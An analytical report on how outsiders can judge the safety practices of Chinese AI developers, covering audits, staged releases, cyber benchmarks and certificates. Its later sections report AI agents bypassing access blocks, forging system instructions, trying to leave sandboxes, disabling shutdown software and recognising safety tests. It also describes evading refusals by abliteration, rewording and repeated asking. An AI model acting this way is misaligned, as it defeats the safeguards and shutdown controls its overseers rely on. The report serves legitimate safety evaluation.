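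American companies publish more frameworks. These don't establish how the companies behave either, but critics need them to make precise objections. For example, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing, but recommended that it end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it evaluate the risks of using a model internally before broad use within the company rather than afterwards.

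### The audit of 857 releases

The best figures so far on how often Chinese developers publish results come from an October 2026 audit by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. The audit covered models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

According to Arab48, the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models. For each one, they recorded the release date, the licence and whether the weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a result only if it was a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They didn't count general claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained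 it to be safe.

| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases fall into neither main group, and the Reuters account in The Indian Express doesn't explain them. They may have included some safety information without reporting a result.

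The timing of the results is at least as informative as the total. For 22 of the 31 releases, the results came after launch. If the weights were open by then, the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

#### Small models and missing comparisons

The 3.6% depends heavily on how SemiAnalysis treated minor variants. Developers often release the same model in several sizes, and SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's result to the others. This rule is reasonable because a smaller version may be easier to jailbreak. But under it, a company that tests only its flagship gets 100% if it releases nothing else and 10% if it also releases nine variants. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages because companies name and count versions differently.

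As an illustration, if each of the 31 results also applied to four other variants, the share would rise to 155 out of 857, or 18%. Excluding research models would change the share much less. Even if all 31 results were for product models, they would cover only 4.2% of the 741 product models.

Hardly any company anywhere published safety results for its language models in 2021, so the early releases are weak evidence of present practice. A count of flagship models from the past year would better show what Chinese developers do now.

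SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches. But Google has also released many small and research models since 2021, so its percentage might be low if counted by the same rules. The 3.6% figure therefore can't measure the gap between the two countries.

The audit also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Leading American developers have published such tests for several of their flagships. This finding is better suited to comparing Chinese and American developers because variants can't explain it. One flagship with such tests, from any major Chinese developer, would have changed the result.

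#### How developers and Chinese experts account for the gap

The Reuters report includes no reply from any of the nine companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the Future of Life Institute's index, but neither did Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

Some people in the Chinese AI industry think their companies have less to test for. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. That might explain why severe-risk tests were missing in 2024, but it is a poor explanation for their absence in the autumn of 2026, after Z.ai had withheld a model's weights because of cyber risk.

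A simpler explanation is that nobody requires the results. Zhang Linghan, the law professor, has said that regular red-teaming is not mandatory in China. SemiAnalysis found that binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and that TC260's third framework has no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do. Companies may also prefer to have a state-backed body test their models. ChinAI reports that companies that register for CAICT's evaluations receive certificates. A certificate would be good evidence of a test, but without a score for the named model, it probably wouldn't count as a result in an audit like this one.

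### How much silence proves

SemiAnalysis stressed that the lack of a published result doesn't prove that a company ran no test. But it can still be evidence, and it is stronger evidence when companies that run tests usually publish the results.

Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that a company tests its models, and let *q* be the share of testing companies that publish. Assume that companies that don't test publish nothing, which is safe unless someone invents results. Then:

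P(company tests, given silence) = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*)

| Share of testing companies that publish | Probability of testing, starting from 50%, after silence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

An analyst who treats a company's silence as near-proof that it doesn't test is assuming that almost every company that tests would publish. That assumption is hard to defend for Chinese developers, though it may be fair in an industry where publication is routine or compulsory.

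The audit itself limits what *q* can be. If all releases are alike, the share with a published result (*d*) equals the share that developers tested multiplied by the share of tested releases for which they published. So *d* = *pq*, and the formula becomes:

P(developer tested the release, given silence) = (*p* − *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *d* at 3.6%, silence about a typical release changes an estimate only slightly, lowering 50% to 48% and 10% to about 7%.

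A developer's silence about safety testing is more informative when the release is a flagship rather than a small variant, and when the company has published results before. Suppose DeepSeek, having once published jailbreak results, released a new flagship without any. An analyst might guess that a company with that record would publish results 60% of the time if it had tested the model. An analyst who initially put the chance of testing at 50% would then lower it to 29% after seeing no results.

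Silence from nine companies is also stronger evidence of missing tests than silence from one, but how much stronger depends on whether the companies decide independently what to publish. If all nine tested for severe risks and each had an independent 20% chance of publishing, the probability that none would publish would be 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so their silence would be fairly strong evidence against the claim that all nine run such tests. But their decisions are unlikely to be independent, because they face the same regulators and watch each other closely. If the usual practice is not to publish, the ninth company's silence adds almost no evidence beyond the first's.

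The lack of a published result can also be evidence of what a test found. Suppose half of all tests go well and half go badly, and companies publish 35% of the good results and 5% of the bad ones. They would publish 20% of results overall, as in the first row of the table, but 59% of the unpublished results would be bad. The published results would make the models look better than they are, even if every result were accurate.

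### DeepSeek's results for R1

DeepSeek's safety disclosure for R1, a reasoning model it released with open weights in January 2025, is unusually good. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. The supplement includes a safety evaluation covering public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own test questions, several languages and resistance to jailbreaks.

DeepSeek claimed that R1 by itself was moderately safe, about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that it became much safer with a separate "risk control system" that screens conversations. The company also acknowledged that R1's better reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable and that fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections.

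Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure from DeepSeek's technical papers, very probably from the supplement, that puts the model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Because the figure is unflattering, it is more believable than most of what companies publish about themselves. It is also the more relevant one for anybody who downloads R1, because the risk control system doesn't come with the weights. The China Media Project's researchers reported that they got around the safeguards on DeepSeek's own website in about five minutes, although the system was presumably active there.

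Peer reviewers can ask a company for missing information, but they don't normally rerun its experiments or inspect its data. DeepSeek added details about its training data and about safety in response to reviewers' comments. It stated that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training, although some web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM, a research centre on large AI models, drew on the supplement for its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* but still couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had gathered some of its material itself or taken it from existing datasets.

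The R1 evaluation also came eight months after the release, so it would count as late under SemiAnalysis's method. It mostly tested whether the model refuses harmful requests. A test of dangerous capability would measure how much the model's answers help someone who gets past the refusals, which matters more for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai is the clearest case of a Chinese developer changing a release because of a severe risk. The case began on 11 July 2026, when co-founder Tang Jie wrote to staff that the company planned to commit resources "on the order of ten billion" to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Inferential Gap presumes that he meant yuan. That would be about $1.5 billion, nearly eight times what MiniMax spent on all its research and development in 2024.

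The letter came after a volatile week for Z.ai's shares and during a share sale that raised about $4 billion. Inferential Gap reads it partly as a justification, to staff and investors, for putting expensive research ahead of short-term revenue. Tang was already interested in the subject, having co-written a paper in 2025 on aligning superhuman AI. But the plan would cost Z.ai nothing until it hired people or bought computing power, and the missed Seoul deadline is a good reason to wait for evidence that it has done either.

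On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would release GLM-5.3 in stages because the model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Subscribers to two of its coding products could use the model immediately. Selected security partners would evaluate it in controlled settings, other developers would then get access through an API, and Z.ai would publish the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and red-teaming. In its blog post, Z.ai indicated that this would take two weeks.

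Z.ai also described different safeguards for the hosted and downloadable versions of the model. On its own servers, it would use a classifier and a monitor of the model's reasoning to look for harmful cyber activity. For downloaded weights, which these tools don't protect, it relied on further training intended to reduce abuse without blocking legitimate security work. It conceded that no developer can control every use of a model once the weights are public.

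#### What the delay is worth

Z.ai did delay the weights but published them before the end of August, so the delay lasted at most 17 days. A delay of that length means little by itself. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after it began offering the model on its own services, and Inferential Gap attributes that interval to technical preparation with partners. The GLM-5.3 delay differs in the reason Z.ai gave and the work it did in the meantime.

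The delay probably also cost Z.ai little money. The company was already selling access to the model through its coding products, and nobody else could host it for those two weeks. The delay is a much weaker signal than cancelling a release or giving up a large customer would be.

A planned release date also makes it harder to tell whether the tests mattered. If Z.ai would have published the weights on schedule even after the red team found something serious on the twelfth day, the evaluation was a formality. Inferential Gap preferred the approach of Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, which makes each stage depend on the results of the previous one and doesn't assume that the weights will be released.

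Outsiders know little about how Z.ai checked its safeguards. It referred to "several security teams in China" without naming them. It also didn't say whether it would test the model after deliberate tampering, which is the most important test for open weights. Researchers have shown that a technique called abliteration can find and suppress the internal patterns that make a model refuse requests. It requires fairly little computing power and no retraining. Good test results before abliteration may therefore be very weak evidence of how safe the model is after a determined attacker has modified it.

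Z.ai disclosed more about capabilities. GLM-5.3 ranked first on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and validating vulnerabilities. Z.ai also published a list, since withdrawn, in which it counted nearly 2,500 real vulnerabilities that the model had identified. The model remained well behind Anthropic's Mythos on two benchmarks for exploiting vulnerabilities. Z.ai called these cyber abilities "emergent", though it had added vulnerability-finding data and environments to the model's later training.

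Inferential Gap considers Z.ai's staged release the first by a Chinese developer for explicit safety reasons, and expects it to put pressure on competitors. The staging is good evidence that cyber risk affected how Z.ai released a model, but much weaker evidence that a bad test result would have stopped the release. It has no bearing on biological weapons. Inferential Gap sensibly proposed following up on how much Z.ai would disclose about its safety evaluations along with the weights, and whether it would start hiring substantially for interpretability.

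### Moonshot's changes to Kimi

Moonshot went further in one respect by changing what a new model can do. Ding and Anderson reported that the company made cuts to the model's offensive cyber functions. Possible reasons include the draft export ban and the problems that outside testers had already found in Kimi K3.

It is also unclear what Moonshot removed. It may have kept cyberattack material out of the training data, so that the model never learned the skills, or trained the model to refuse, which leaves the skills available to anyone who suppresses the refusals. A press report would describe either as cutting a function, but only the first would do much to prevent misuse of an open-weight model. An evaluator could tell which method was used by removing the refusals and measuring what the model can still do.

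### What the technical papers admit about agents

Developers are often more candid in technical papers than in their safety statements. Colville searched the papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 for signs of an incident like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had identified reward hacking as a main cause of that attack, and Colville found that the Chinese laboratories were all struggling with reward hacking too.

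Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek each reported agents that used whatever network access they had to look for answers outside the test, including on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek gave the fullest account, in which an agent that had been denied access to GitHub reached it by other routes, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. Moonshot wrote that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

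DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a named author on some of this work. Thorbecke reports that he co-wrote a recent paper, possibly the same one, that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy".

These admissions are better evidence about practice than any of the commitments. DeepSeek could not have described how an agent got around a block unless it had kept detailed logs and someone had read them. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they report would be a mistake, because DeepSeek would rank worst for having looked hardest or written most openly. A company that reports no incidents may have better-behaved agents, or it may not be monitoring them.

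Companies also have ordinary scientific reasons to publish this material. Reward hacking makes training less effective, other engineers want to know how to prevent it, and a paper that solves the problem improves the laboratory's reputation. An agent breaking into another company's computers, by contrast, could have legal consequences and would anger the victim. Colville found no Chinese paper that disclosed such a break-in or an agent escaping a properly secured sandbox, and no outside evaluator had produced evidence of either.

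How reassuring that is depends on whether a developer would disclose such an incident. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has had one, and that 10% of laboratories that had one would admit it in a paper. Finding no admission lowers the analyst's estimate only to about 18%. Even in the American case, Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI did. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so Colville expects public disclosure by developers or victims to be less reliable in China.

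Comparing the papers reveals some omissions. MiniMax has written candidly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in training realistic chatbots, but not about whether its agents try to leave their sandboxes. In late September, Alibaba's AI group published a study comparing its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox in search of answers. Alibaba had an obvious interest in publishing that about a competitor, but it also reported that Qwen3.8 made such attempts. The study didn't measure how many attempts succeeded.

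Moonshot described its difficulties in controlling Kimi K3 but did not mention that the agent tended to look for answers outside its sandbox. In August, Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested the model in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to a list of websites, and Kimi K3 immediately accessed GitHub.

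## Checking the claims by testing released models

Evaluators can test how Kimi K3 behaves in a sandbox without Moonshot's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and most people can pay to query a hosted one through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the developer's servers. The results don't depend on the developer's word, and other evaluators can repeat the test. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for roughly 95% of Chinese releases, and for those, outside tests may be the only safety results anyone ever sees.

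Open weights allow closer inspection than an API does. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an interview with a Beijing company that tests models, points out that researchers can have little access to the internal mechanisms of closed systems. Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas a developer can change a hosted model at any time.

Outside tests often come too late to affect a release. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished testing the model on 8 July and published its findings on 17 July. By then the weights had been public for a month, and nobody could withdraw them.

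### What a test measures

Capability tests measure what a model can do, refusal tests measure how often it declines harmful requests, and agent tests measure whether it follows its instructions when given tools and a long task.

The first two are easy to confuse because refusals lower capability scores. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI couldn't finish a cyber benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. An evaluator who scored those refusals as failures would conclude that Claude was bad at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) avoided this problem by using versions of the leading American models without their outer filters to test capability, and versions with the filters to test refusals.

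Results also depend on how the Chinese model is run. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding filters, and it cautions that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results. Testing the weights alone is appropriate if the concern is a criminal running the model on private hardware, but it may understate the protection on Z.ai's own service. CAISI's refusal figures compare a Chinese model without added filters to American models with their filters, so they don't show which developer trained its model better to refuse.

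### British and American tests of cyber capability

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks. Some would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and others normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as a model five months older.

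AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular also found the model strongest on narrowly defined tasks.

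The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But measuring the lag in months can understate the difference in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a model from before those jumps.

However, AISI gave every model the same number of tokens (fragments of text), and Chinese developers charge less for tokens. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which would narrow the gap if repeated attempts help.

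CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2 using a method from exam scoring. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and finds the values that best fit all the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

On the scale in CAISI's charts, a model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4 and solves it about 71% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to Opus 4.6's.

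UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together before its weights were public, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their tests because of the model's hosting arrangements.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, CAISI's report | 21.4% | not tested | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
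| ExploitBench, joint report | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. The 76.2% in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) is an average for unnamed models, so readers can't check it. It is well above the best score in CAISI's report from the same month, presumably because the joint test included newer models or used a different setup.

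Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% (at 95% confidence). The simulated network has no active defenders and was built with a route through it, so success there doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run company. But real attackers do seem to find Chinese models useful. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

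Outside tests can also check a developer's claims about its model's capabilities. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 performed roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics. But GLM-5.2 achieved 86% of Opus 4.8's score on a public software benchmark and only 69% of its score on a private one, whose questions are much less likely to have leaked into training data. Z.ai had published no results for CAISI to check on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

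### Two accounts of GLM-5.2's refusals

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI found that the model refused most malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Quoting only one of these results could make Z.ai look either reckless or responsible.

For cyberattacks, the likely explanation is the wording of the requests. CAISI's 30 requests had a clearly malicious purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose, the model never refused. With only ten tasks, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 26%. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting this kind of work either. The safeguards seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the model would be helping to do, and a competent criminal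 can leave out the malicious purpose.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, which implies that it refused some. SaferAI may have chosen tasks that sounded more like ordinary science. CAISI also scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed answer that would ruin the experiment counts against a model as much as a correct one.

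Refusal rates for single requests can also make a model look safer than it is. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. If a model refuses 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times will get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

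Most of these assessments cover one or two models at a single point in time. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began with a report on the third quarter of 2025, tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. It covers cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks that Chinese developers' own publications mostly leave out.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

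An index can rise sharply even when safeguards improve, because risk also depends on capability, and a threshold can magnify a modest change. Suppose an index is zero until a capability score passes 50, and above that equals the number of points over 50 multiplied by the share of harmful requests the model answers. (This formula is illustrative, not Concordia AI's.) A model that scores 55 and answers 40% of the requests has an index of 2. Its successor scores 70 and answers 30%, so its index is 6, three times as high, although its capability score is only 27% higher.

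A new version of an index may also use different tests or a different formula. Before calling the rise a trend, an analyst should check that Concordia AI scored the older models by the new method too. An analyst interested in one developer should look at its capability and refusal results separately, since the developer may regard higher capability as the purpose of a new model.

### CAICT's assessments and certificates

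CAICT's tests are the closest thing to official public evidence on how safe Chinese models are. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. These were tests of coding models, so a "high risk" rating doesn't mean that a model could help build a biological weapon.

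Totals like these don't identify the two high-risk models, and Ding found that CAICT anonymises most of its results. In another case, CAICT reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Outside researchers can't rerun the test on an unnamed model, and its developer faces no public pressure to fix it.

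In the 2026 round, companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July and then issues certificates. Voluntary entry can make the industry look safer than it is. For example, suppose 10 of 20 models would get a high-risk rating and companies have a fair idea which ones. If they enter nine of the ten safer models and two of the others, 2 of the 11 published ratings (18%) will be high-risk, when the true figure is 50%. The bias was probably smaller in July 2025, since all three companies publish weights and CAICT could have tested many of the models without the companies' cooperation.

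A certificate's value as evidence depends on its category. The 2026 tests that Ding noted included ones for the trustworthiness of development platforms and the safety of AI smartphones. A certificate for either would provide almost no evidence about severe risks.

In February 2026, CAICT added a frontier section to its own benchmark which, according to AI Safety in China, includes deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But the categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and during 2025 it had published results only on hallucinations and coding security. A frontier score for a named model would be the most useful thing CAICT could publish, but companies are unlikely to volunteer for testing if they expect a bad score.

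### Agents that may recognise a test

Fangcun AI's assessment of DeepSeek is unusual because a Chinese group published critical results about a named Chinese model. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API, without money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier versions in several tests. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2%.

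The drop to 2% suggests that the model mostly follows instructions about shutdown when someone gives them. An operator can easily add such an instruction, but many won't know they need to. Fangcun ran its tests from 4 to 25 October and the model came out on the 17th, so it very probably ran the earlier tests on previous versions.

Fangcun also cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found something similar in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this ability had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

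Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model recognises 60% of tests, misbehaving in 5% of those and 40% of the rest. The evaluator would measure a misbehaviour rate of 19%, while the rate in ordinary use might be 40%. A good result on an agent test is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, at least until the evaluator has checked the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test.

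### Why evaluators disagree

Different tests of the same model can give very different results. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced scores from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, on which DeepSeek's R1 got 0.98 out of 1 on one set of safety questions and 0.47 on another. Its average over five sets was 0.87, which is high enough to hide the bad result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 and 0.92 on the same two sets.

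*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, 2026) found that results also depend on the language of the prompts and whether they include pictures. If a developer trained its model's refusals mainly on the Chinese questions its regulator requires, the model might score worse in English than in Chinese. Running the same questions in both languages would show how much of a gap between Chinese and American models comes from the language of the test.

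The tools used with a model can affect test results as much as the model does. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 scored 39% at finding one type of flaw, ahead of two setups using Anthropic's Claude Code. Semgrep's own system scored 53% to 61%. In a test by Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, and Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own software. Both companies' products beat GLM-5.2 in their own tests. The products may be better, but vendors are also likely to publish results that favor them.

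Other evaluators have interests too. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that the industry shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities. Fangcun is a company with products to develop, and its chief executive told Global Times that the assessment didn't mean the problems were specific to DeepSeek. It makes sense to give more weight to findings that go against these interests, such as CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack as an agent than other open-weight models.

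Evaluators sometimes disagree about what safety means. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* gives Zhipu's GLM-5 a C (63 out of 100). The model scored 96 for resisting sociopolitical harm and 0 for resisting historical revisionism, and the certificate also grades it on human rights and opposition to authoritarianism. These are legitimate concerns about a Chinese model, but anyone who took the C as a grade for severe risks would be badly misled.

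### From a refusal rate to a developer's practice

GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks, which shows that the downloadable version had weak safeguards against such requests. The result is much weaker evidence of what Z.ai did. The company may have measured the risk and accepted it, perhaps because security professionals want this kind of help. It may also have tried and failed to train the model to refuse, or it may never have checked whether the model would comply.

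An analyst might start with a 50% chance that Z.ai tested for this before release, and guess that the result would appear in 50% of cases if it had tested and 90% if it hadn't. These illustrative guesses give a likelihood ratio of 0.56 and lower the probability that Z.ai tested to 36%. That is a real change, but far from enough to justify accusing Z.ai of not testing.

The same tests contain some evidence in Z.ai's favour. GLM-5.2 refused overtly malicious requests and seemed to withstand public jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that Z.ai deliberately trained it to. But a model can also pick up refusals from training text generated by another company's model. Low capability scores are ambiguous too, because Chinese developers have begun removing offensive cyber functions, and a poor score may reflect that choice rather than a lack of skill.

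Comparing successive versions helps more. Z.ai was clearly paying attention to cyber risk by August, when it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 over it, and it wanted its safeguards to allow legitimate security work. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 could still turn a browser's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders do similar work to check how urgent a fix is, so the result is roughly what one would expect from a developer that knew about the risk and decided to leave much of the capability in place. It doesn't establish whether Z.ai had thought about the risk in June.

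## What public sources do not reach, and what has been closed

No test of GLM-5.2 can show whether Z.ai's managers discussed its cyber risk before they released it. If they did, the evidence is in an email or a meeting note that was never public, and an outsider would have to find someone who was there. Other sources used to be public. People abroad could once read a purchase notice on a government website in Anhui, a province in eastern China, but the province's servers now block foreign visitors. An archive may hold a copy.

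### What was never public

A developer's most capable model is often one that nobody outside the company has used. The CAC's registers generally leave out internal systems, so outsiders have to rely on technical papers and announcements. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The announcement shows ambition, but not whether such a model already exists or what Alibaba's staff let it do. Papers are a little more informative, but they mostly appear after a model's release, and a company may never publish one about a model it trains and then abandons.

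The cyber scores that Z.ai released with GLM-5.3 are the closest thing to a published result from internal tests of dangerous capabilities. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai put the model's ExploitBench score at 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that nobody had independently verified the company's results. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical article about the release, reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and GLM-5.2 solved 29 on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model has to build working attacks. Cyber scores also help sell a coding model, while a score for helping with a pathogen would attract few customers, so the cyber results are a poor guide to whether Z.ai ran biological tests too.

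Outsiders usually learn of a decision to delay or cancel a model only if the company announces it, as Z.ai did with the weights of GLM-5.3. Otherwise they see a long gap between releases, or a company keeping a model closed, and have to guess why. A cancelled model might leave only a skipped version number. In the spring of 2026 Alibaba kept its best model proprietary for the first time. Transpacifica's newsletter article *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says some observers wondered whether other companies would follow. Observers could interpret Alibaba's choice only after DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published their weights, which suggested that Alibaba had made a business decision.

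There is even less evidence on how well developers protect their weights from theft. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), a risk consultancy's summary of a Reuters report, notes that Chinese officials discussed making theft or leaks of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law. That shows officials thought the technology worth protecting, but it is almost no evidence of how well companies protect it. This protection matters most for models that a company keeps closed or hasn't released yet. There is also little public evidence on safety budgets. The closest figures are MiniMax's total research spending and Z.ai's promise of ten billion for interpretability, and neither shows what the company spends on safety now.

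Private instructions from regulators sometimes leak. On 7 July 2026 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that the commerce ministry had led meetings with AI companies, reportedly including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to their best models. The ministry published draft export controls in October, so the sources were right about the general subject. But officials had also discussed restricting funding for AI start-ups, which an export catalogue wouldn't cover, so the draft doesn't show whether anything came of that. Leaks also tend to concern matters that several companies know about. A private instruction to a single developer to remove a capability would be much harder to detect, and outsiders can't rule out that such instructions were given before Moonshot and Tencent cut their models' cyber functions.

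### What the state learns about incidents

If an agent did serious damage, Chinese regulators would probably hear about it within hours. The CAC's incident-reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* translates the full text, and none of its 14 sections requires a company to tell the public.

| Who runs the network | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Deadline for passing on the most serious cases |
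|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour | The department that protects their sector, and the police | 30 minutes |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | 2 hours | Their own cyberspace office | 1 hour |
| Everyone else, probably including most AI developers | 4 hours | The CAC's provincial office | 1 hour |

The four-hour limit is looser than the one hour in the earlier draft, according to Mondaq's *China Releases Final Measures on Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*.

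The duty to report begins at the second-lowest of four severity levels, but English sources name that level differently. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) calls it "relatively major" and the next level up "major", while China Law Library translates the lower level as "major". Anyone who reads both could easily put the threshold one level too high.

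Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) lists some of the criteria. An incident counts if it disrupts utilities, transport, medical care or other parts of daily life for more than 100,000 people, or for over 30% of a city-level region's population. A leak of important data counts if it seriously threatens national security and social stability. The grading guide attached to the 2023 draft used figures for the highest level such as 10 million people without water, power or transport, the personal data of 100 million people, or direct losses of 100 million yuan. The final figures may differ.

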